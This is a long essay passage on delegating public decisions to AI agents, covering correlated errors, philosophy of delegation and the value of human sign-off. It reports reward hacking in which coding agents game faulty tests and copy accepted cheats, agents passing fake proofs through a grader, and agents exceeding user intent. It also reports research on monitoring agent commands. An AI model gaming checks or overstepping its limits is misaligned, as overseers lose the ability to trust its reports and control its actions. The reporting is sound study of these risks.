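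Models may fail together because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from Kim and colleagues' study. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot that all the models shared would look like a hard question. They conclude that their experiments cannot distinguish shared blind spots from hard questions.

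These studies compare different models on the same question, so they bear on whether a person rejected by one system can expect better from the next. They don't measure how strongly one agent's mistakes will be correlated across the benefits office's files. The swap test also asks whether human decision-makers would have failed on the same cases. If they would, replacing them with AI adds no correlation. In hiring, racial discrimination varies a great deal between employers, according to research cited in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), so an applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer may do better elsewhere. Widespread use of similar models could remove that chance.

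### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also become more alike while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

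Other agents worked in teams and could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw these cheats, 34 percent still cheated. Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission, but the file also showed them a method they would otherwise have had to invent.

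In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours. After the planted agent cheated, 11 percent of the others cheated in the next round, and 30 percent did three rounds later. The rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final overall rate was 12 percent instead of 30. Warnings worked much less well after the automatic check had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment where this happened, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warnings.

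So a principal who tests one agent alone may underestimate both the error rate of a team and the correlation between its errors. It is uncertain how far this applies to other work, because all the tasks were programming problems and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but fresh agents working from their notes cheated only slightly more than usual. The effect also depends on the model, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

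In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents, one agent discovered on its own how to get fake proofs past an automatic grader, and the trick spread through a shared library. The agents cleared the 34 remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About a quarter of the agents objected by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

### Good decisions and quick repairs

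Scale multiplies good decisions too. In 2019, San Francisco's district attorney used software to find about 8,000 old marijuana convictions that qualified for clearing under a new law. Very few of the people convicted had applied, and lawyers would have taken far longer to find the cases in paper files. The software applied a fixed rule and was not an AI agent, but an agent good at spotting families who were owed money could do the same for a benefits office.

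Shared mistakes may also be easier to notice and repair. An office that usually gets a few hundred complaints a month should be alarmed by 12,000. If forty officials each misread irregular pay in their own way, someone has to find forty different errors and retrain forty people. If one agent misreads it, a single correction fixes every later decision, and the office can rerun old files to find the families it owes. On this view, correlated error may do more harm in the month it happens but less over ten years.

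This is a strong reply when somebody notices the pattern and has the power and will to act on it. But a fault present from the first day causes no sudden rise in complaints, and staff who check the agent's work may be too tired to see it. An office can also keep correcting the cases that reach a tribunal without changing the method, as happened in Australia under Robodebt. Correction comes too late for people whom a fleet of drones has already killed. Among agents that learn from one another, even an announced correction may not be enough. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

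### Instructions that work like laws

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. A judge who sends a thief to prison can point to the law, while a legislator has to explain why the law should exist. A director who tells an official to stop one family's payment is more like the judge. But a director who tells an AI agent to reduce overpayments until further notice is closer to the legislator, because the order covers families who have not yet applied and takes effect without anyone deciding again.

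If so, the director must justify the instruction as a legislator would justify a law, to everyone it will affect, including those it will treat wrongly. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that laws must be public, clear and reasonably stable, among other things, and that officials must apply them as announced. An agent's method can easily fail these requirements. For example, a mother cannot explain her back pay in advance if nobody has told her that the office compares payroll records.

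American constitutional law recognizes two protections that such a family may lack. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear landowners' objections before charging them individually for paving a street. In 1915, after Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent, the Court held that no owner had a right to an individual hearing. When a rule affects that many people, their protection is their power over those who make it. When an AI agent stops a family's payment, there may be no official who hears from the family first, and voters cannot object to a rule that the agent chose for itself. Since 1970, the Court has required a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments, so an American office that let an agent stop them before a hearing would probably be breaking the law.

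Many standing instructions need no such defence. Someone who tells an agent to turn away all sales calls has made a general rule, but the callers have no right to a conversation and lose very little. The comparison with law is strongest when the principal controls something important that people can't get elsewhere, or when so many principals use similar systems that nobody can avoid them. Older offices also relied on written guidelines that needed the same defence, but someone in the office could usually give it. Legislatures that let a government agency write rules normally limit what those rules may do, but an order to "reduce overpayments" sets no limits.

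## Acts that depend on who performs them

If the benefits office's agent never made a mistake, it would pay every eligible family on time, and most objections to using it would disappear. Some supporters of the break view think certain acts should stay with people even then, because a machine that performed them perfectly would still be doing something different. If they are right, better engineering cannot make it acceptable to delegate those acts.

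### Apologies, vows and condolences

In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University emailed students after a mass shooting at another university and urged them to take care of one another. The office disclosed in a note at the bottom that ChatGPT had helped write the message. Students were angry, and the office apologised. The advice was ordinary, but a message like this is supposed to show that somebody has thought about the people who receive it.

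Officials could cause this kind of offence long before they had AI. A machine added the signature of Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, to more than 1,000 letters of condolence to the families of dead soldiers. In 2004 he admitted that he had not signed them personally and promised to sign the letters himself in future, although their wording would stay the same.

A messenger can deliver an apology, and a friend can help with the wording, but only the person who did the wrong can admit to it and regret it. Vows are similar. Montana lets some couples marry while both are absent, with two stand-ins speaking the vows. It is the couple who marry, because they chose each other and delegated only the speaking. If a woman told an AI agent to find her a suitable husband and promise him whatever he wanted, she would not yet have made a vow.

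Delegating the decision to apologise or marry therefore changes the kind of act, even if the words are perfect. But delegating it to a person does too. A man who pays his assistant to work out why his wife is upset and apologise for it has not apologised either. To support the break view, we need acts that any suitable person could perform but no machine could. Public acts such as sentencing are better candidates. If a judge falls ill, a colleague can pass sentence in her place, so it makes sense to ask whether software could.

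### Private prisons

Legal scholars have asked a similar question about private contractors. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a privately run prison. The court thought it enough that the company's motives were economic, even if it treated prisoners exactly as a public prison would, according to Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*

Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, argue that privatizing public services erodes citizens' shared responsibility for them, however well the contractors perform. Their main examples are private prisons and mercenary armies, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. They developed the theory in a 2024 book, *Reclaiming the Public*. As Volokh summarises it, citizens are free and equal only if the people who make the rules over them act in their name. This requires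 that officials' decisions reflect the public's point of view and that the public be responsible for them. On this view, the whole community confines a prisoner when a public guard locks the cell, but if the guard works for a company, one private person is confining another.

Volokh, who defends the idea that public and private providers are interchangeable in principle, is not convinced. He argues that some officials care only about their pay, and that a prison company may employ former wardens who care a great deal about prisoners. If contractors escape the standards that bind public agencies, the government can write those standards into the contract. In an earlier article, *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*, he points out that the state is an abstraction and has to act through somebody, and that employees and contractors are both private individuals who work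 for it for pay.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being employed by the government changes the nature of a guard's acts. It also makes machines harder to rule out in advance. If the state can act through any person it properly authorises, we need a further reason why it cannot act through software.

### The reasons behind a decision

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli looks for that reason in what officials are thinking. In *The Privatized State* (2024), a reply to critics of her book of the same name, she defines freedom as not having one's plans depend on another person's merely private will. Someone who lives on a philanthropist's gifts is unfree in this sense, even though the gifts only add to their options.

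In Cordelli's main example, voters instruct lawmakers to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. Wealthy donors happen to want an identical law and promise the lawmakers future benefits for passing it. The lawmakers pass it because of the promise, and 1,000 people get jobs. The donors then change their minds and give the lawmakers nothing. Nobody can complain about the law itself, but she argues that the lawmakers carried out the donors' will and not the public's.

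In Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, two judges took money from a man who had built private detention centres for children. One of the judges sent children there after hearings that often lasted only minutes. The state's supreme court later threw out thousands of the convictions. Some of the children had presumably done what the police accused them of, and an honest judge might have detained a few of them. Even so, it is hard to believe that those few received the public's judgment.

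Pietro Maffettone, a critic of Cordelli, suggests that benefit claimants might gain power if they could choose which of twenty private firms assesses their eligibility. Cordelli answers that more choice may help them escape abuse, but they would still depend on a private will. Many claimants would probably accept that dependence in exchange for a fair assessment. Her point is more persuasive where people cannot leave, as in a prison.

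### AI that the state runs itself

Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* that the decisions of a state-owned AI system would not be public ones, even though the system has no shareholders to please and no career to protect. If private motives are what disqualify contractors, such a system might be closer to the ideal official than most officials are. But decisions made in the public's name must be open to view, participation and challenge, and Dorfman and Harel think AI often fails these conditions for structural reasons, not because of a temporary weakness in the technology. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about public administration and cautions that its concerns would probably remain even if bias and opacity were fixed.

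These are good conditions for any government office to meet, but they concern how an office decides more than who decides. Australian officials designed Robodebt, but it was hidden from the people it affected and very hard to challenge. San Francisco's software for clearing marijuana convictions applied a law that anyone could read. If a legislature debated and published an AI system's method, and people could appeal to an official, it is not obvious which condition the system would fail. Dorfman and Harel could reply that nobody can debate a method that an agent invents overnight. This is a strong objection to ordering an agent to "reduce overpayments", but it applies equally to an official who invents a secret method.

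Cordelli gives a clearer reason to object to some uses of a perfect machine. She discusses a rival theory, defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, that people are free if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with them. A computer that made all the laws would seem compatible with that kind of freedom, provided the computer is not an agent, because nobody would dominate anyone. Cordelli takes this as a reason to prefer her own theory, on which citizens must be able to help shape the laws, not just live under good ones. She would reject an enlightened dictator for the same reason, even one who made better decisions than a democracy.

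That argument is about making laws. It is much weaker against software that applies laws citizens have made, because citizens still take part in shaping those laws. The benefits office's agent falls in between, because the legislature decided who is entitled to money but the agent decides how to check whether someone qualifies.

Governments also buy most of their AI from companies, so the older arguments about contractors apply directly to these suppliers. Cordelli warns that a government that outsources a lot becomes dependent on its contractors and loses the information it needs to supervise them. Elena Icardi, another of her critics, summarises this as a loss of "epistemic" and "practical" control over what happens to citizens. The Pentagon allowed itself months to replace Anthropic's models, which illustrates this dependence.

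### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments specific to machines in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a robot that follows rules cannot exercise it. They say, in a passage quoted in Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight*, that moral judgment requires at least one of several abilities, such as moral imagination, and that robots cannot have any of them. This argument has turned out to be a poor prediction of how machines behave. Today's language models learn from enormous numbers of examples instead of following a list of moral rules, and they can discuss hard cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Whether they experience anything while doing so is a separate question.

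The second argument does not depend on how well machines perform. Suppose a man who hates an ethnic group enlists in a just war so that he can kill its members. He follows the laws of war and shoots only people a good soldier would also have shot. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. Purves and his coauthors infer that killing someone for the wrong reasons is morally worse, even if the target is legitimate. They think an autonomous weapon could not act for the right reasons, which would count against using it, though a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh this defect.

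An obvious objection is that an artillery shell doesn't act for reasons either. Purves and his coauthors can answer that the gunner's reasons explain where the shell lands, whereas nobody's reasons explain an autonomous weapon's choice of target. But a gunner who shells a trench usually knows nothing about the individual men in it. He fires because enemy soldiers are there, and a commander can send a drone to attack enemy soldiers for the same reason. The drone may choose its targets hours later and miles away, which weakens the connection between the commander's reason and the target but doesn't remove it.

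The hateful soldier may also trouble us for reasons that do not apply to a machine. We expect him to behave worse when nobody is watching, and we dislike the thought of him enjoying himself. A machine that feels nothing does not hold its victims in contempt. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that saving a drowning man is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or in hope of a reward, and that the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer. If Mill is right, a machine's lack of good reasons does not make a strike wrong. Philosophers who think that intentions affect permissibility will disagree, but they can look at the commander's intentions.

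So this argument does not show that killing by a machine is a different kind of act from killing by a gunner. It works much better for condolences, because the recipient cares mostly about why someone wrote.

### Dignity and anti-personnel weapons

Others argue that the wrong lies in how the victim is treated. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), compares killing in war with a criminal trial. A court cannot take away someone's liberty unless people hear the case and weigh the evidence. Asaro argues that taking a life likewise requires a human to consider whether it is justified, and that a killing is arbitrary if nobody has done so. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people.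 In later work he emphasised that an autonomous weapon reduces its victims to data and leaves them no one to ask for mercy.

On December 3, 2026, the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*. It calls for an urgent ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC official Laurent Gisel said in August that the organization wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and those that target human beings (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Anti-missile systems on warships already fire by themselves, but the ICRC notes that they generally operate in controlled surroundings against clearly defined military objects.

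Much of the ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people is about mistakes. In its position paper (2026), the ICRC argues that lawful attacks on people are especially difficult to ensure because their legal protection can change just before a strike, for instance when a fighter is wounded. It cites the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. In its working paper of August 2026, it adds that autonomous weapons could kill fighters who are trying to surrender and could spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. These are strong reasons for a ban now, but most of them would not apply to a weapon that never misread a surrender.

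The dignity argument would still apply to that weapon. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) says anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". An earlier essay, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), also raises equality, warning that automated force will fall hardest on people least able to build or resist it.

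Critics of the dignity argument question whether the alternatives are any more dignified. A man killed by a bored gunner ten miles away has nobody to appeal to either. Potential victims may also care more about surviving than about who decides. Suppose soldiers taking a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and drones would kill four. It would be strange to choose the soldiers out of respect for civilians when six more of them would die. Heyns answered that if letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, no level of technical competence could justify it. That position is consistent, but following it would mean that six more civilians die for a principle many of them would reject.

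A ban on weapons that target people would also fail to cover many deaths. The drone sent to destroy the enemy's fuel supply targets an object, so the ban would not apply to it, even though it kills the man walking past. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing from the campaign group Article 36, supported such a ban but stressed that it would not be enough by itself. Neither kind of ban currently exists. In November 2026, an international conference on conventional weapons failed to agree to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiating binding rules, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

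### Bearing the weight of a decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka applies similar ideas to judges and doctors, who usually have more time than soldiers and owe duties to particular people. She argues that something is missing when AI makes their most serious decisions, even if human experts would have decided the same way. In her view, somebody has to "bear the moral weight", which takes more than passing on a computer's result. That person must understand what the decision will do to this patient or defendant, endorse it as their own judgment, and take responsibility for carrying it out.

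Susienka's argument relies on *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as persons. She holds that a defendant receives it when the judge sees him as an equal in a vulnerable position. An AI system might treat every defendant equally and still fail to give any of them this respect. She also objects that such a system judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few ways.

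The objection to statistics is weaker than the rest, because judges estimating whether a defendant will reoffend also rely on what similar people have done. An AI also doesn't have to ignore the details of a case. A current language model can read the whole file, including a letter from the defendant's mother, which a busy judge may only skim.

A more serious difficulty is that, if recognition requires attention, many people do not get it from human officials now. The children in Luzerne County appeared before a human judge, and it did not help them. Susienka would say that the judge failed in his duty, which is true and gives the children a complaint against him that they could not have against a machine. But an institution cannot defend human decisions on the grounds that judges are thoughtful if it gives its judges only four minutes a case.

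Susienka also argues that judges who apply a law to one person after another have to keep asking whether the law is a good one. If software did the sentencing, judges and citizens might stop asking, even if every sentence were correct under current law. This seems right, and it is a reason for people to regularly confront what their laws do, but they can do that without a human deciding every case.

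### Which acts survive the objections

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished penalties, such as parking tickets, from punishments, such as imprisonment, which also express the community's condemnation. Cameras and software already issue speeding fines in many places, and few drivers feel that a person should have considered their case, but they would feel differently if a computer sent them to prison for manslaughter.

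Condemning someone, like apologising, involves having an attitude towards what a person did and being prepared to defend it. If an AI worked out exactly the sentence that a wise court would pass, but no official adopted that judgment, nobody would have condemned the offender. The state would have confined him for the right length of time without punishing him in Feinberg's sense. Unlike an apology, condemnation can come from any judge with the authority to give it. It is therefore an act that a suitable person can perform and an AI cannot, at least on the common view that an AI does not hold such attitudes.

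Even if a legislature can condemn people in advance, someone must still judge that a particular person committed the crime, and in serious cases a jury does so. In England, the law requires a life sentence for every adult convicted of murder. The judge has no choice about that part of the sentence, and software could presumably apply the rule, but it applies only after a conviction. This leaves a fairly modest requirement that an official or jury accept the condemnation as their own on the public's behalf. An official may take an AI's advice about everything else, including the length of the sentence.

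This also helps answer the objection that a defendant may prefer the more accurate decider. Suppose judges wrongly imprison six defendants in every hundred and software would wrongly imprison three. An innocent defendant would be foolish to insist on the judge. But releasing someone doesn't require condemning anyone, so a court could let software block a prison sentence and still require a judge to impose one. This would keep most of the gain in accuracy. One drawback is that crime victims might reasonably want a human to explain why an offender went free.

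Pardoning requires less individual attention than sentencing. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned Vietnam War draft evaders as a group. Software could have found everyone who qualified. But if a president told an AI agent to pardon whoever deserved it, the agent would be deciding when the country should show mercy, a decision the Constitution gives to the president.

The argument about condemnation mostly does not apply to killing in war. Soldiers may lawfully kill an enemy conscript who has done nothing wrong, so killing him does not condemn him. The case for keeping people involved in such decisions rests on the risk of error, accountability and a soldier's ability to refuse, all of which depend partly on how weapons and armies behave in practice. The argument does apply when a government kills a named man because of what he has done, since that is much closer to passing a death sentence.

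Most of the benefits office's work also doesn't depend on who performs it. If a perfect AI agent decided who is entitled to food money, no one would lose anything they should want from a human. Accusing a mother of fraud, as the Dutch tax authority did to thousands of parents, is different because it condemns her. An official who makes such an accusation should believe it and be ready to defend it to her face.

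### Governing people and completing tasks

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger handover. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

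Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might also make decisions faster. Amodei said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete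 a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its reporting.

Amodei's comparison with autocracy is close to Cordelli's argument about the enlightened dictator, and it gives a reason to reject government by AI even if the AI makes no mistakes. A self-driving car, by contrast, does not decide what its passengers owe one another, so they can want the safest driver and lose nothing if that driver is a machine.

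The distinction between a task and governing is harder to apply to work that could be described as either. Distributing a society's resources is clearly governing, even if an AI does it efficiently and according to human values. "Reduce overpayments" sounds like a task, but an agent that invents its own method is making rules for families who had no part in choosing them. The office could make the job a task again by having accountable people set the rules in public and the agent only apply them.

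## What human approval catches and what it misses

Instead of rewriting the rules, the benefits office could let the AI agent keep its method and have an official approve each decision to stop a payment. This kind of human approval, given for a particular action before it takes effect, is called a *sign-off*. It is an obvious safeguard and often easy to add, but how much it achieves depends on what the office wants from it.

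### What a signature is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision. Some, such as slowing a system down or protecting people's jobs, have nothing to do with making better decisions. The scholars complain that lawmakers rarely say which reason they have, which makes it impossible to tell whether adding a human has worked.

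Three of these reasons matter most here. The official may catch the agent's mistakes. She may become responsible for the decision. And the family may get a decision from a human, which matters for a few acts, such as condemning someone, no matter how accurate the machine is. An office can get one of these without the others. If the official approves everything, she catches no mistakes, but her name is still on the file. A second program might catch more mistakes than she would, but nobody could hold it responsible.

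Michigan's unemployment agency shows why people hope a reviewer will catch mistakes. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking the tax refunds and wages of those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44 percent when a human reviewed them. Even the lower error rate is far too high, and review may not account for the whole improvement, because the reviewed cases may have been different to begin with.

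### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an unusually direct test of human approval of an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these requests with a separate AI model that checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

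A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
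|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89 percent. The testers blocked about 17 percent of those that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. The check's performance did not change with the length of the session.

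In everyday use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, because nearly all the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users' settings reveal more. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written rules that let Claude Code run practically anything without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

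Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want the program built differently, so this figure doesn't measure how often users detect problems. But it suggests that people do read requests for approval that concern what they want done and don't arrive fifty in a row. An official asked to approve an agent's plan to stop payments before writing to families might well object, but she might miss the problem if she saw only one stopped payment after another.

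Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in interrupting customers less often. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A programmer protecting her own company's records would probably check more carefully, but raising 13.6 percent to anywhere near 89 would still take a very large improvement.

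The comparison also leaves out how often the check wrongly blocks acceptable actions, which matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from the company's own use and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

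Users should have an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic therefore says that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes themselves. Its study measured what people do when they get permission prompts all day, not what they do when they review carefully.

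Data from real sessions show a difference in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

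### Adding a person to the automated check

In the study, adding the testers to the check would have helped very little. The check caught 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught 6 of those 116, which would have raised the total to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

At their overall detection rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands. They caught fewer, probably because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. This is another case of correlated error, so multiplying the two miss rates overestimates the safety of the combined system.

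The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Adding a reviewer like the testers would reduce that only to 10.4 percent. A reviewer who saw only the few actions the check flagged as doubtful might do much better, since she would be less tired and have a reason to be suspicious. Or she might do worse, if she assumed that anything dangerous would already have been blocked. The study did not test either arrangement.

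### What a review is worth

A version of Learned Hand's formula for negligence shows when it makes sense to have a person review an action. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer detects a harmful action, and H the size of the harm. On average, each review prevents p × d × H of harm. Reviewing also takes time, which costs c, and the reviewer will wrongly stop some good actions. If she stops a fraction f of them and each mistake costs G, the review is worthwhile when

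p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × G

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action would cost $50,000. The expected loss is then $50 per action. A reviewer who detects 17 percent of harmful actions saves an average of $8.50 per action, while one who detects 5 percent saves $2.50.

Now suppose that a minute of the reviewer's time costs $1, that she wrongly stops one good action in 100, and that each such mistake costs $200 in delay and repeated work. Those mistakes add about $2 per action, so each review costs about $3. Reviewing is clearly worthwhile at the start of her session but loses money by the end.

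By the same calculation, an automated check that catches 89 percent of harmful actions saves $44.50 per action. Adding a human reviewer who performs as reviewers did in Anthropic's study saves only another 28 cents. At $3 per review, the reviewer is worth adding only if the harm would exceed about $530,000. Even a poor reviewer can be worth having for catastrophic mistakes, but not for ordinary ones that software mostly catches.

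The values of p and d also depend on what the office sends for review. If it sends only riskier actions, of which one in 100 is harmful, a fresh reviewer saves $85 per action. She also has fewer actions to review, so she is more likely to stay fresh.

H has to include the family's losses as well as the office's. An office that refuses to put a number on the family's losses still has to decide how many reviewers to hire. Approving forty thousand decisions a night at one minute each would take about 83 officials working eight-hour shifts. Five officials working the same shifts would have less than four seconds for each decision.

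### Recruiters, bankers and judges

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so results like Anthropic's may not carry over to ordinary work. Studies of professionals reviewing recommendations in their own field help somewhat, but they mostly concern older kinds of AI that only give advice.

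In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI systems, some programmed to be fair and others not. The professionals were just as likely to follow the unfair systems as the fair ones, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). If they had been correcting for discrimination, they should have rejected the unfair advice more often. Using a fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, so an employer may reduce bias more by choosing a fairer system than by asking staff to watch over an unfair one.

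Other reviewers often disagree with the software, but not always for good reasons. *Man and machine* (2026), which reviews research on AI in the courts, reports a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who studied sentencing, found that the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Some of those departures may have reflected mercy and others prejudice. Another study found that some judges who departed from the algorithm's advice outperformed it, apparently by using additional information well, but others did not.

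An office cannot judge its reviewers by counting how often they overrule the machine, because they may overrule it in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The office would learn much more by planting known errors among the files, as Anthropic's study did.

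### Twenty seconds for a target

Disturbing reports of hurried approval come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants for the Israeli army to kill. One of his sources said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male (extract in Longreads, 2024). An intelligence officer told Abraham that he had "zero added value" beyond giving a stamp of approval (Common Dreams).

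Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) puts the number of people on the list at 37,000. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check them all in about 26 eight-hour days. Fortune (2024) reported, based on accounts it had not verified itself, that the army knew the system was right only about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would reveal some of these mistakes, but it could not clear a man whom the software had wrongly marked as a militant.

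Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army disputes their account. It says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation. It also describes its software as a tool for managing intelligence, not for creating targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the reviews were as short as reported, the likely reasons are excessive trust in the machine, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Pressure and fatigue would affect reviewers of any long list, including one written by humans.

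The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raised the same worry. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Pentagon's AI systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the military struck that many in the first 38 days, an average of more than 340 a day. Officers supposedly reviewed every target, but Stanley did not say how long the reviews took. Fast software could in principle leave officers more time to think. But Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

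On the first day of that campaign, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had since become a school. Officials blamed human error, and Klare writes that it is unclear whether AI played any part. Either way, a reviewer who checked the target against those maps would have found no discrepancy. More time would have helped only if she had used it to check another source, such as a recent photograph. The benefits office has the same problem if its official checks a stopped payment against the payroll figure that misled the agent.

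Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious blunder, but Abraham's source took four times as long and still described himself as a "rubber stamp".

### Blame without control

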